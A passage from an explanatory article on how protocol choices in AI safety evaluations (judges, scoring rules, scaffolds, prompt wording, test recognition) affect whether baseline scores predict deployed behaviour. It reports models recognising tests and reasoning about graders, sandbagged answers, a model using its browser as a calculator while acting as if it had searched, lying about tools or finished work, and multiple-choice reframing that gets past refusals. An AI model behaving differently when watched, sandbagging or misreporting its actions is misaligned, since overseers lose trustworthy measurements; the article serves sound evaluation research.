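GPT-5.5 and Opus each rank themselves first. On Grok's conversations, where neither is judging itself, Opus gives a rate 17 points higher than GPT-5.5 does. The gap grows to 33 points on Opus's own conversations and disappears on GPT-5.5's. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but so would each model avoiding only what it regards as deceptive. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the judges need different amounts of evidence before they flag something, which could also explain the pattern if Opus's conversations contain more borderline cases.

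The scoring rule matters too. If each of k criteria has an independent false-alarm rate of α, a perfectly honest conversation fails with probability

1 − (1 − α)^k.

If a judge has a 2% false-alarm rate on each of ten criteria and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%, so a model that never deceived anyone would score 82%, the same as GPT-5.5. The judge's real error rate is unknown, but splitting a rubric into finer criteria can make a model look worse because each criterion adds another chance of a false alarm.

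Fogliato and colleagues repeated the exercise for responses to people in crisis, the representation of disability, and guesses about people's sensitive attributes. Reruns changed each rate by only a few points. For crisis responses, the way of eliciting the behaviour mattered most, and the rate differed by more than 30 points between the worst case and a natural mixture of situations. A scoring rule that failed a conversation only if it violated most of the applicable criteria changed the crisis rate by 8 points. The effects for disability were similar but smaller. For sensitive attributes, no change moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points.

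The 30-point gap arises because one rate measures the worst case and the other measures the typical case, not because of a measurement error. A developer can reasonably want both rates, but shouldn't use one to forecast the other.

### Whether fine-tuning made a model less safe

Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on harmless material can weaken its safety training. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that this finding depends on how one measures safety. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 dangerous requests from four collections. Another model, Llama Guard, classified each response as harmful or not.

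After training on the GSM8K mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more often on BeaverTails-Intent. A researcher who used only one of these benchmarks would report that the training had made the model safer or less safe, depending on which one they chose.

The choice of judge can also change the result. A second judge checked whether the model had complied with each request. Compliance differs from harm because a model can answer a dangerous question with safe general information. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general instructions, harmful responses became rarer between the first and fifth passes over the data, while compliance mostly rose.

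Some of the answers counted as harmful made no sense. Training on the ARC science questions, whose answers are single letters, led the Qwen models to answer dangerous requests with single letters too, and Llama Guard marked many of these as unsafe. In the most accurate version of Qwen3-4B trained on ARC, the harmful rate was 48.7%, up from 27.0% before training. Qwen3-4B's rate fell to 8.5% after training on GSM8K. Llama Guard's errors probably account for at least part of the rise after training on ARC.

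Vishnubhotla and colleagues would count a meaningless letter as a safe response. This seems right for that conversation, but the rating is weak evidence of how the model will behave in later use, because the fine-tuned model will mostly face multiple-choice questions. Other research they cite found that turning a dangerous request into a multiple-choice question can get around a model's refusals. They suggest rewriting safety tests in the format the model will see in use and measuring whether its responses are coherent.

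They also want researchers to measure how well the model learned its task. Harmful responses generally became more common in the first one or two passes over the data and rarer after that, while accuracy on the task kept rising. A study that stops after one pass may therefore report damage in a version that nobody would deploy. Selecting the most accurate version avoids an arbitrary stopping point.

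A safety score alone can miss a loss of accuracy. SafeLoRA restricts fine-tuning so that it interferes less with a model's earlier safety training. On a set of science questions, the safest SafeLoRA version of Llama-3.2-1B reduced harmful responses from 10.8% to 6.0%, but accuracy fell from 55.4% to 46.3%. But SafeLoRA made Qwen3-4B both safer and more accurate on GSM8K.

### Rewording the question

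The wording of a prompt can change a safety score too, but small tests can't measure the effect well. In a five-day project in 2026, a team tested 14 models on honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each prompt, with changes such as typing errors, a different tone or a hypothetical framing. The team expected larger models to be less sensitive to rewording and deeper changes to have larger effects, but the results didn't clearly support either prediction.

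The design may explain this. The honesty and persuasion probes had two original prompts each, and the sycophancy probe had three. Each model answered every original 20 times and every variation four times. A variation on the honesty probe therefore produced eight yes-or-no results per model, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points if the true rate is one half. Many baseline scores were also close to 0 or 1, so a rewording could move them in only one direction.

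On sycophancy, nearly all the models changed more between wordings than between repeats of the original, which suggests that wording matters. The clearest effect was that hypothetical framing made models more sycophantic. More capable models seemed less affected, but this trend depended largely on a few weak Llama models. With 26 variations and three probes, a few consistent-looking effects would appear by chance. The repeats are still useful, because without them every random change would look like an effect of wording.

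### Response bias

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only dangerous requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score despite being useless. Giving the same answer regardless of the question is called response bias. One of their sources, XSTest, also has 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, which could reveal this problem, but they left those out.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) measured this bias in models that look for security flaws in code. It tested them on pairs made up of a function with a known flaw and the same function after a programmer fixed it. A model that can identify the flaw should flag the first version and clear the second.

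Researchers often score such models with F1, which treats the functions separately and combines the share of flaws found with the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of flawed functions flagged, FP is the number of fixed functions flagged, and FN is the number of flawed functions missed. Suppose that a model ignores the code and flags each function with probability p. On n pairs it gets TP = pn, FP = pn and FN = (1 − p)n on average, so

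F1 = 2p / (1 + 2p).

A model that flags a fifth of all functions at random scores 0.29 and one that flags everything scores 0.67, although neither can tell flawed code from fixed code.

Cichoń and Dmitruk's main results cover seven models on six sets of pairs. F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both functions in a pair, and only 0.16 with how often it got the pair right. These are the results for five of the models on the largest set, with 1,000 pairs:

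| Model | F1 | Flagged both | Flagged only the flawed one | Flagged only the fixed one | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 81.9% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.67 | 53.0% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.63 | 53.3% | 17.7% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 44.3% | 20.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.52 | 41.1% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 6.8 |

The net score is the percentage of pairs a model got right minus the percentage it got backwards. Random flagging gets pairs right and backwards equally often, so its net score is zero on average. GPT-5.2 is level with Grok-4.3 on F1, but its net score is less than half of Grok-4.3's. The percentage of correct pairs can also mislead. Qwen3-8B gets more pairs right than Opus, but it also gets many more backwards.

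The net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 37 of the 68 models in the full study. However, nearly all the models gave both functions the same answer more often than they would have by guessing independently on each, so their answers were not random and mostly depended on the code that the two versions share.

Training can change response bias without changing a model's ability to tell the two functions in a pair apart. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested eight models that other people had altered to stop them refusing requests. Seven had net scores within 3.5 points of the originals'. But the altered Qwen3-4B flagged both functions in 7% of pairs, down from 26%, and cleared both in 74%, up from 47%. F1 could therefore change a lot just because a model became more or less cautious, and the baseline F1 would do little to predict that change.

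### Activation probes and averaging

An activation probe might avoid this bias because it reads a model's internal activations instead of its answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained activation probes to score the flawed function in each pair higher than the fixed one. On pairs of nearly equal length, the median probe succeeded 78% of the time. Six models were tested with both methods, and their written verdicts were right 50% to 57% of the time across all pairs. The activations therefore contain information that the verdicts don't reflect. But the probes mostly detected code that a fix had added. Where the fix removed code, their median success rate was only 55%.

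A model produces a separate set of activations for every token, so the protocol for an activation probe must also specify which tokens to average. One researcher trained probes on 287 honest or deceptive role-playing responses, then tested them on 912 multiple-choice answers, some of which were sandbagged, meaning the model deliberately did badly. The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one. Chance would give 0.5.

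The researcher used Llama-3.2-3B to compare two ways of averaging. Each was tested on the original responses and on a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer:

| Tokens averaged | Original responses | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The probe ranked the original responses largely in reverse with whole-response averaging and did slightly better than chance with the last four tokens. The fixed sentence raised one score and lowered the other, so a researcher who tried only one method would draw the wrong conclusion about the other method. The two changes differ by 0.40 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.45). Correcting an error in the code that built the training responses left this difference almost unchanged, at 0.395.

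This result doesn't show that formatting caused the original reversal. The fixed sentence removed the model's reasoning as well as its format, and each averaging method had its own trained probe. Guessing from the source of each question alone gave an AUROC of 0.946 on the test set, so a probe that learned to recognise the source could look like a good detector of deception.

### Recognising a test

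A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. This is part of the difference in conditions between a baseline and later use, even if the evaluator never intended it. If a model recognises a share q of tests, misbehaves at rate a when it does and at rate b when it doesn't, then

measured rate = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the tests it recognises and in 1% of all other situations, including real use. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate is 0.19%. If the next version recognises 99%, the measured rate falls to about 0.11%. The new version looks safer, although it still misbehaves in 1% of real use.

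Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how well GPT-5.2 distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They showed it records of its own runs and asked which came from a test. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each kind of test, but also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The clues in its reasoning were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py.

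To check whether GPT-5.2 thinks about being tested without being asked, Williams and colleagues had a second copy of the model read the first copy's reasoning. The first copy explicitly considered that it was being evaluated in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone would grade or oversee it in 62% and 76% of the test runs, compared with 0.12% of conversations. Some of this difference may come from the subject matter, since tests of scheming often involve oversight, which rarely comes up in people's everyday questions.

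OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of alignment tests, though this awareness doesn't always change what a model does. A low rate of misbehaviour on an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in use.

### Rates before and after release

The most direct check is to compare a model's test results with its behaviour after release. Outside researchers generally can't see the private conversations this requires, but OpenAI published two such comparisons of its own models in 2026.

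In the larger study, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations. Williams and colleagues also compared the misbehaviour rates with results on Challenging Prompts, a set of real users' prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

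The table shows results for three kinds of misbehaviour. The test columns give the percentage of unsafe responses to Challenging Prompts, and the use columns give the number of cases per 100,000 replies after release:

| Model | Hate, test | Hate, use | Violent wrongdoing, test | Violent wrongdoing, use | Extremism, test | Extremism, use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 1.8 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
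| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 | 38.0 | 4.1 | 19.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 17.8 | 2.1 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 39.0 | 2.9 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 4.6 |

For hate, the test correctly predicted whether the rate in use would rise or fall from each model to the next. But the rank correlation across the four models is zero. For example, GPT-5.4 scored half as high as GPT-5 on the test but had more than three times its rate in use. For violent wrongdoing, the test predicted the wrong direction for every change, and the rank correlation is −0.8. For extremism, all four models scored zero on the test, so the scores couldn't rank them. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation well, and users' requests may also have changed between releases.

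Simulated conversations predicted the direction of changes better than Challenging Prompts did. In the categories that Challenging Prompts covers, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were the ties at zero for extremism. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

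Predicting the actual rates was harder. Predicted and later rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across categories and models, but a high correlation is easy to get because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A fairer test compares the simulation with a forecast that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and Williams and colleagues found no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66).

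The evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than Challenging Prompts is also weaker than it first appears. The forecasts made before GPT-5.4's release gave a p-value of 0.13. Williams and colleagues then improved the simulation before looking at the later rates, and the p-value fell to 0.006. After seeing the rates, they corrected errors in the data, which raised it to 0.047. They therefore don't treat this result as confirmation.

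The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the later rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Most of the largest errors remained, so these errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

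Using the same grader before and after release prevents a difference between graders from showing up as a change in the rate. But if that grader always misses a certain kind of deception, the forecast can look accurate even though both rates are too low.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models wrote new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. For each kind of misbehaviour, the study ranked the models by how often they misbehaved in the WildChat replies and by how often they did so in real use. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.57, so old public conversations can provide a rough guide to which model will misbehave more. In a related analysis of three models, Williams and colleagues found that WildChat correctly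 predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

WildChat also produced almost the same ranking of 11 models from several companies as Petri, Anthropic's automated safety audit (ρ = 0.97). This shows that the two probes agree, but there were no rates from actual use to check either ranking against. Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri is designed to find rare and serious failures, but its overall score may mostly reflect common ones.

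Errors in predictions from WildChat were about 37 times as large for agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or finished work, as for other kinds. This is probably because the old conversations contain few agent tasks. Simulating an agent is also difficult because its tools depend on files and websites that change, and letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

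Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses in coding tasks. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then used a third model to distinguish simulated runs from real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the second model lacked these materials. GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in the simulation were also similar to its real ones. This was an easier test than forecasting a new model's behaviour, because the original records came from GPT-5.4 itself. A new model may use its tools differently, which makes the original record less useful for simulating the tools' responses.

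## How to test whether a prediction survives a change of protocol

OpenAI could compare its forecasts with what its models did after release. Researchers without such data can repeat a study and change one part of it, and what a failure suggests depends on the part they changed:

| What changes | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The result was luck, or the model or software changed without anyone noticing |
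| The questions | The result depended on those questions, perhaps because the model had memorised them |
| The protocol | The baseline partly measured how the researchers ran the test |
| The models | The relationship holds only for some model families or generations |

The repeat with no changes should come first, because it shows how much results vary by chance. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues find that pass@k often gives unstable rankings when each model gets few attempts. They instead estimate each model's success rate with an interval. If all success rates are equally plausible beforehand, c correct answers in n attempts give an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). With 10 attempts each, a model with 3 correct gets 33%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 61%, and one with 5 correct gets 50%, with an interval from 23% to 77%. These intervals overlap so much that another run could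 easily reverse the models' order.

A repeat can also fail because the model has changed. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) compared small models that explain security flaws in code. Partway through, the program that ran the models converted two of them to new files. One new file was identical to the study's own model file, so the rest of that comparison was between the model and itself.

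*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging reduces the noise from particular questions, prompt wordings and reruns, but not the effect of a temperature or scoring method that stays fixed throughout. Only a test under a different protocol can reveal that effect.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another, and came last in a third. But each model attempted only 15 tasks per scaffold, once each, so many of these differences are only one task. Repeated runs would show which differences are real.

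### Five claims about prompts

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tried to replicate five claims about how a prompt affects a model's reasoning. They picked 750 questions by hand from five benchmarks, because many benchmark questions contain mistakes, and gave them to six models with and without each change to the prompt.

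Adding "Let's think step by step" improved results by about 36% on average in the original study, but had no effect on average here. Telling the model that it was an expert or that the task mattered to the user's career raised accuracy by about one percentage point, which was not significant. Describing the user as very educated or very uneducated made no significant difference. Repeating the question, a method called Re-Reading, helped only the two Llama 3 models.

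These failures are hard to interpret because the questions, most of the models and some of the wording changed at once. Newer models often reason step by step without being told to, which could explain why the instruction no longer helped. Vaugrante and colleagues reply that it didn't help GPT-3.5 either, which often doesn't reason this way by default. The tests for single models also had little statistical power. With 150 questions per benchmark, even a rise of 8.7 points for one model was not significant.

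Vaugrante and colleagues recommended using cleaner questions, keeping the same benchmarks throughout a study, testing a variety of models and reading answers more carefully. Other researchers did much of this over the next two years. In 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models in a standardised way, and by 2026 some researchers were preregistering studies that test every model under every protocol.

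### Every model under every protocol

Such a study has a crossed design. Suppose that four models get these scores:

| Model | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 | Protocol 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 70 | 53.3 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 50 | 53.3 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 60 | 63.3 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 55 | 68.3 |
| Average | 55.0 | 65.0 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, defines three quantities for such a table. The model effect is a model's average minus the overall average, and the protocol effect is a protocol's average minus the overall average. Adding both effects to the overall average gives a predicted score, and the interaction is the actual score minus the predicted one. For model A under protocol 3, the predicted score is 59.6 − 6.3 − 0.8 = 52.5 and the actual score is 70, so the interaction is +17.5. For model D under the same protocol,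 the interaction is −12.5.

To see how much each part contributes, square the effects and add them up over all 12 scores:

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 506 | 36% |
| Protocol | 204 | 14% |
| Interaction | 713 | 50% |
| Total | 1,423 | 100% |

Every forecast holds when the protocol changes from 1 to 2. Each score is exactly 10 points higher under protocol 2, so the ranking is identical. If the study had tested only these two protocols, the interaction would have been zero.

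Most forecasts fail under protocol 3. Its ranking of the models has a correlation of −0.4 with the ranking under either of the other protocols, and model D drops from first place to third. Predicting scores by adding the average difference of 3.75 points to the protocol 1 scores is off by 26 points for model A and 19 for model D. Only two of the six pairs of models keep their order under all three protocols (C and D always beat B).

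With only one run per combination, the interaction also contains noise. If each score came from 30 fresh questions, chance alone would produce an interaction of about 500, which is most of the 713 here. Repeated runs can separate this noise from the real interaction. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) also simulated studies in which each model had one fixed set of preferences, to find out how much interaction its method would report when there was none.

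Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use the same kind of split to ask whether an agent benchmark would rank models in the same order with new tasks and scaffolds. With t tasks and s scaffolds,

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t·s)).

M is the variance of the lasting differences between models, T is the variance of the interaction between models and tasks, S is the variance of the interaction between models and scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. With unlimited tasks, the reliability becomes M / (M + S/s), so adding tasks can't make up for too few scaffolds. If we treat the three protocols in the invented table as a random sample and the scores as free of noise, M is about 17 and S is about 119. A ranking from one protocol then has a reliability of 0.12, and a ranking from the average of all three has a reliability of 0.30.

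On 22 agent benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. The estimates for single benchmarks are rough because each has few scaffolds, and nine of the 22 have only two or three. The scaffolds can also have few models in common. On the programming benchmark USACO, only one of the 13 models was run with both scaffolds.

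Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, planned to test six models on each of four safety benchmarks under each of four set-ups: a direct question and three scaffolds. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call to the model, and combines the results. It lowered the average rate of safe answers by 7.3 points, while the other two lowered it by 0.8 each. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A forecast based on the average effect would have wrongly predicted a drop for Llama 4.

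In Gringras's analysis, the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation, and its interaction with the model explains another 0.5%. These shares are small largely because the analysis uses single safe-or-unsafe responses, which vary a great deal even for one model in one set-up. The percentages in the invented table use average scores, so they aren't comparable with Gringras's. The gap between Gringras's set-ups still reached 47.5 points for one model on one benchmark.

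### From baseline to outcome

A crossed design lets us check a forecast step by step. The first step is to correlate baselines with outcomes separately within each protocol. This removes the false correlation in the earlier example of six equal models.

A high correlation within each protocol doesn't show that the prediction survives a change of protocol. Suppose training adds 10 points to every score in the table of four models. The baseline then predicts the outcome perfectly within each protocol, including protocol 3, but baselines from protocol 3 have a rank correlation of −0.4 with outcomes from protocol 1. Protocol 3 suits model A for the same reason before and after training, which raises the correlation within that protocol.

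The next step is to predict outcomes under a protocol that the baseline did not use. If the covariance between baseline and outcome falls, the drop estimates how much of the original covariance came from the fit between particular models and the protocol. This works only if the new protocol measures the models well enough. If they all score near zero, the forecast will fail because there are almost no differences to predict.

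With enough models, a regression can use all the data at once:

outcome = a constant for each protocol + b × baseline + error.

The separate constants absorb any advantage that a protocol gives to all its models, so b depends only on comparisons between models tested under the same protocol. Adding an interaction between protocol and baseline would test whether b differs from one protocol to another.

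This regression can't estimate b when every model has its own protocol, because there is then one constant for each model, and the constants can fit every outcome exactly whatever the value of b. If model A scores 40 under one protocol and model B scores 60 under another, the 20-point gap could be due to ability, protocol or both, and no statistical method can separate them without further assumptions.

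*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared a small Qwen base model with its post-trained version. The base model wrote gibberish in the chat format, so it got plain prompts while the post-trained model got chat prompts. On questions about the model itself, "philosophy" appeared in fewer than 9% of the base model's answers and 34% of the post-trained model's. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training and prompt format.

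*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) avoided the problem by running every model in both formats. One of its measures is how firmly a model prefers an answer, in logits (units of log-odds):

| Model | Plain format | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base model, 70 billion parameters | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama post-trained model, 8 billion parameters | 5.0 | 5.9 |

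The post-trained model is firmer in both formats, so that conclusion survives the change of format, but the gap is 1.5 logits in one and 3.8 in the other. Testing each model only in its usual format would have produced a gap of 2.4 logits without showing that its size depends on the format.

Closed models usually can't be tested at each stage of training, because their developers don't release the base versions. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) therefore studies three families of open models with published checkpoints from each stage. The three families use only two training recipes, so the results may not apply to models trained with other recipes.

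### Re-scoring stored answers

The easiest way to control for a protocol effect is to rescore stored answers with a new extractor, judge or scoring rule, as Lyu did to separate gains in format from gains in accuracy.

Ghifiardi and Rachman used this control to check an apparent improvement. With a shorter prompt, the share of explanations that cited only code the model had been shown rose from 0.56 to 0.72. In their stored results, 8 of the 80 explanations under the new prompt cited nothing, and the scoring rule had left these out. Counting them as failures lowers the new share to 0.65. They could not recheck the 57% they had published for an earlier run, because nobody had kept its answers.

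Re-scoring can correct an error in answer extraction but not a faulty prompt, as two errors in Gringras's tests of commercial agent frameworks show. One extractor accepted any single capital letter as an answer, including the "I" in "I can determine that". Correcting it cut the apparent gap between two frameworks on factual questions from 48 points to 15. In another test, a program had left the answer options out of the prompts, so no model ever chose "unknown", and the frameworks seemed to make the models more biased. A new extractor could not fix this because the models had never seen the options.

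The same limit applies to scaffolds and budgets. Stored answers don't show what the model would have done with a larger budget or a different tool. A researcher can often estimate the effect of a smaller budget by cutting stored answers short or using fewer attempts, if the model didn't adapt to the original budget.

Because re-scoring takes little effort, researchers can also try many rules and keep the one that gives the best correlation. Gringras found that replacing the language-model judge with a search for keywords that signal a refusal would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. The safest course is to choose the main scoring rule before seeing the results and report the others as checks.

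### Plans made in advance

Preregistration extends this to the whole study. Researchers publish their hypotheses, protocol and analysis before they collect data, which limits their freedom to pick the analysis that looks best. Gringras showed how large that freedom can be by running 384 combinations of analysis choices. In about 74% of them, a scaffold with a second model call as critic showed a significant improvement in safety, although the main analysis showed a decline of 0.8 points. These checks did not catch the extractor error, which Gringras found by reading the models' answers.

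Researchers often change their registered plans. Starace registered runs with the models' reasoning switched on but ran them with it off, and completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs. Gringras first registered a set of sycophancy questions that turned out to test factual knowledge. Both published the changes. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) goes further and treats all its claims as "descriptive only" after any recorded change of plan.

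Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had to amend their plan for *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* because of a protocol effect. The paper studies how well a written description conveys a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A model labels texts using the description, and its score reflects how well its labels agree with those of other models. On 65 of 1,270 concepts, scores levelled off at a low value as models became more capable. Every model in the main study was post-trained, so the researchers wanted to know whether post-training had caused the low plateau.

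Spangher and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. They gave both the same plain prompt with six worked examples, because base models can't use a chat template. They call this prompt a scaffold, though it isn't agent software. They also had labels from six of the post-trained models in the chat format, so they could measure the effect of the prompt. Switching between the two formats changed a model's labels about as much as replacing the model with a neighbouring one. On a separate capability test, Qwen2.5-7B beat Qwen2.5-14B with the plain prompt (2.03 to 1.61) but lost to it in the chat format (1.66 to 2.00).

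Spangher and colleagues originally planned to require that the labels agree between the two formats. Before seeing the comparison of base and post-trained models, they decided to require agreement between the scores for whole concepts instead. The change is reasonable because their claims are about concepts, but it makes the test easier, since differences on single texts can cancel out. Even so, only the Qwen2.5-32B pair passed all three checks that apply to a single pair, and its family failed a fourth, which required capability to rise with model size. Spangher and colleagues therefore call the results descriptive.

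On average, post-training raised agreement by 0.034 to 0.036 on the other concepts but by only 0.008 on the 65 that had levelled off. In the Qwen2.5-32B pair, the base model did better on both groups, so the evidence that post-training helps is weak. The extra chat-format labels also helped avoid misreading the base models' results. Adding those results to the analysis moved 13 of the 65 concepts into the group that models can learn, but adding the post-trained models' results from the same plain prompt moved 12, so the shift is little evidence that base models understand these concepts better.

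In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used several layers of controls to test whether models can predict their own behaviour. For example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees, for each school or university subject, and then asked the model to predict these rates. The study covers nine tests and 12 model set-ups, and excludes cases where noise would hide any pattern.

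Models that saw the exact test questions predicted their own rates with an average correlation of 0.24. On its own, this might look like modest self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar compared it with predictions that don't require any:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
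| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The last row is a consensus baseline, which predicts best because the same situations tend to cause trouble for many models. After accounting for it, a model's prediction about itself still had a small correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20), but this could reflect a general understanding of the questions. The same control would be useful for ordinary baseline scores, since a model's score on each question may predict its later score only because some questions are hard for every model.

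Blandfort and Pawar developed their methods on one part of the data, fixed their claims, and then scored the rest of the data once. In the first part, models seemed to predict themselves better than others mainly on two of the tests. On the new data, that advantage was −0.11 on one of those tests and 0.03 on the other. They report that three of the outcomes they had specified in advance failed to replicate. A frozen test set like this protects against results that depend on particular questions, but not against a protocol effect present in both parts.

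They also tested the models in newly written scenarios of the same kinds, where behaviour had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour on the original tests. So even a direct measurement can be a poor baseline if the scenarios differ.

### A common protocol or the best one for each model

An evaluator can test all models under one fixed protocol or look for the best protocol for each. A fixed protocol requires fewer test runs and prevents one developer from gaining an advantage through extra tuning, but it may suit some models better than others. In the table of four models, model A scores 40 under protocol 1 and ranks last. If each model uses its best protocol, A scores 70 and ties with C for second place.

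A model's best score also depends partly on luck. If three protocols are equally good for a model and each is tested on 30 fresh questions, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. With ten protocols, it will be about 14 points too high, so a developer can get a better score for the same model by trying more protocols. *Harness-Bench* (2026) avoids this bias by choosing scaffolds on some tasks and measuring their benefit on others. It compares choosing one scaffold for all models with choosing one for each model.

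A common protocol sometimes comes close to the best one for each of several models. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the OpenCode scaffold performed well relative to each model's best scaffold, and about equally so for all three models compared. But a common scaffold can favour a model that was trained in it. *DCAS* (2026) recommends reporting scores from at least one scaffold that the model was not trained in, and preferably from several.

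As with scaffolds, the choice between best-protocol and common-protocol scores depends on how the outcome will be measured. Best-protocol scores are better for forecasting what developers will achieve with their own tuning, and common-protocol scores are better for forecasting results on a standardised leaderboard. But if an evaluator publishes only best scores, every model may have been tested under a different protocol, and nobody can then separate ability from protocol. An evaluator who can run both protocols should publish the common score for every model, with the best score beside it.

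### What to report with a baseline

For other researchers to reuse a baseline score, they need:

- The exact version of the model, checked for every response. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered instead of Gemini 3 Pro.
- The questions, the full prompts with any chat template, the sampling settings, the token limit, and the scaffold with its tools.
- The extractor or judge, the share of answers it couldn't read, and how those answers count. In Gringras's study, one scaffold lowered Gemini's safety rate by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and raised it by 0.6 if they were left out.
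- The number of runs and how much their scores varied.
- The models' complete responses, so that others can score them again.
- Any protocols the researchers tried before choosing this one, and any changes to their plan.
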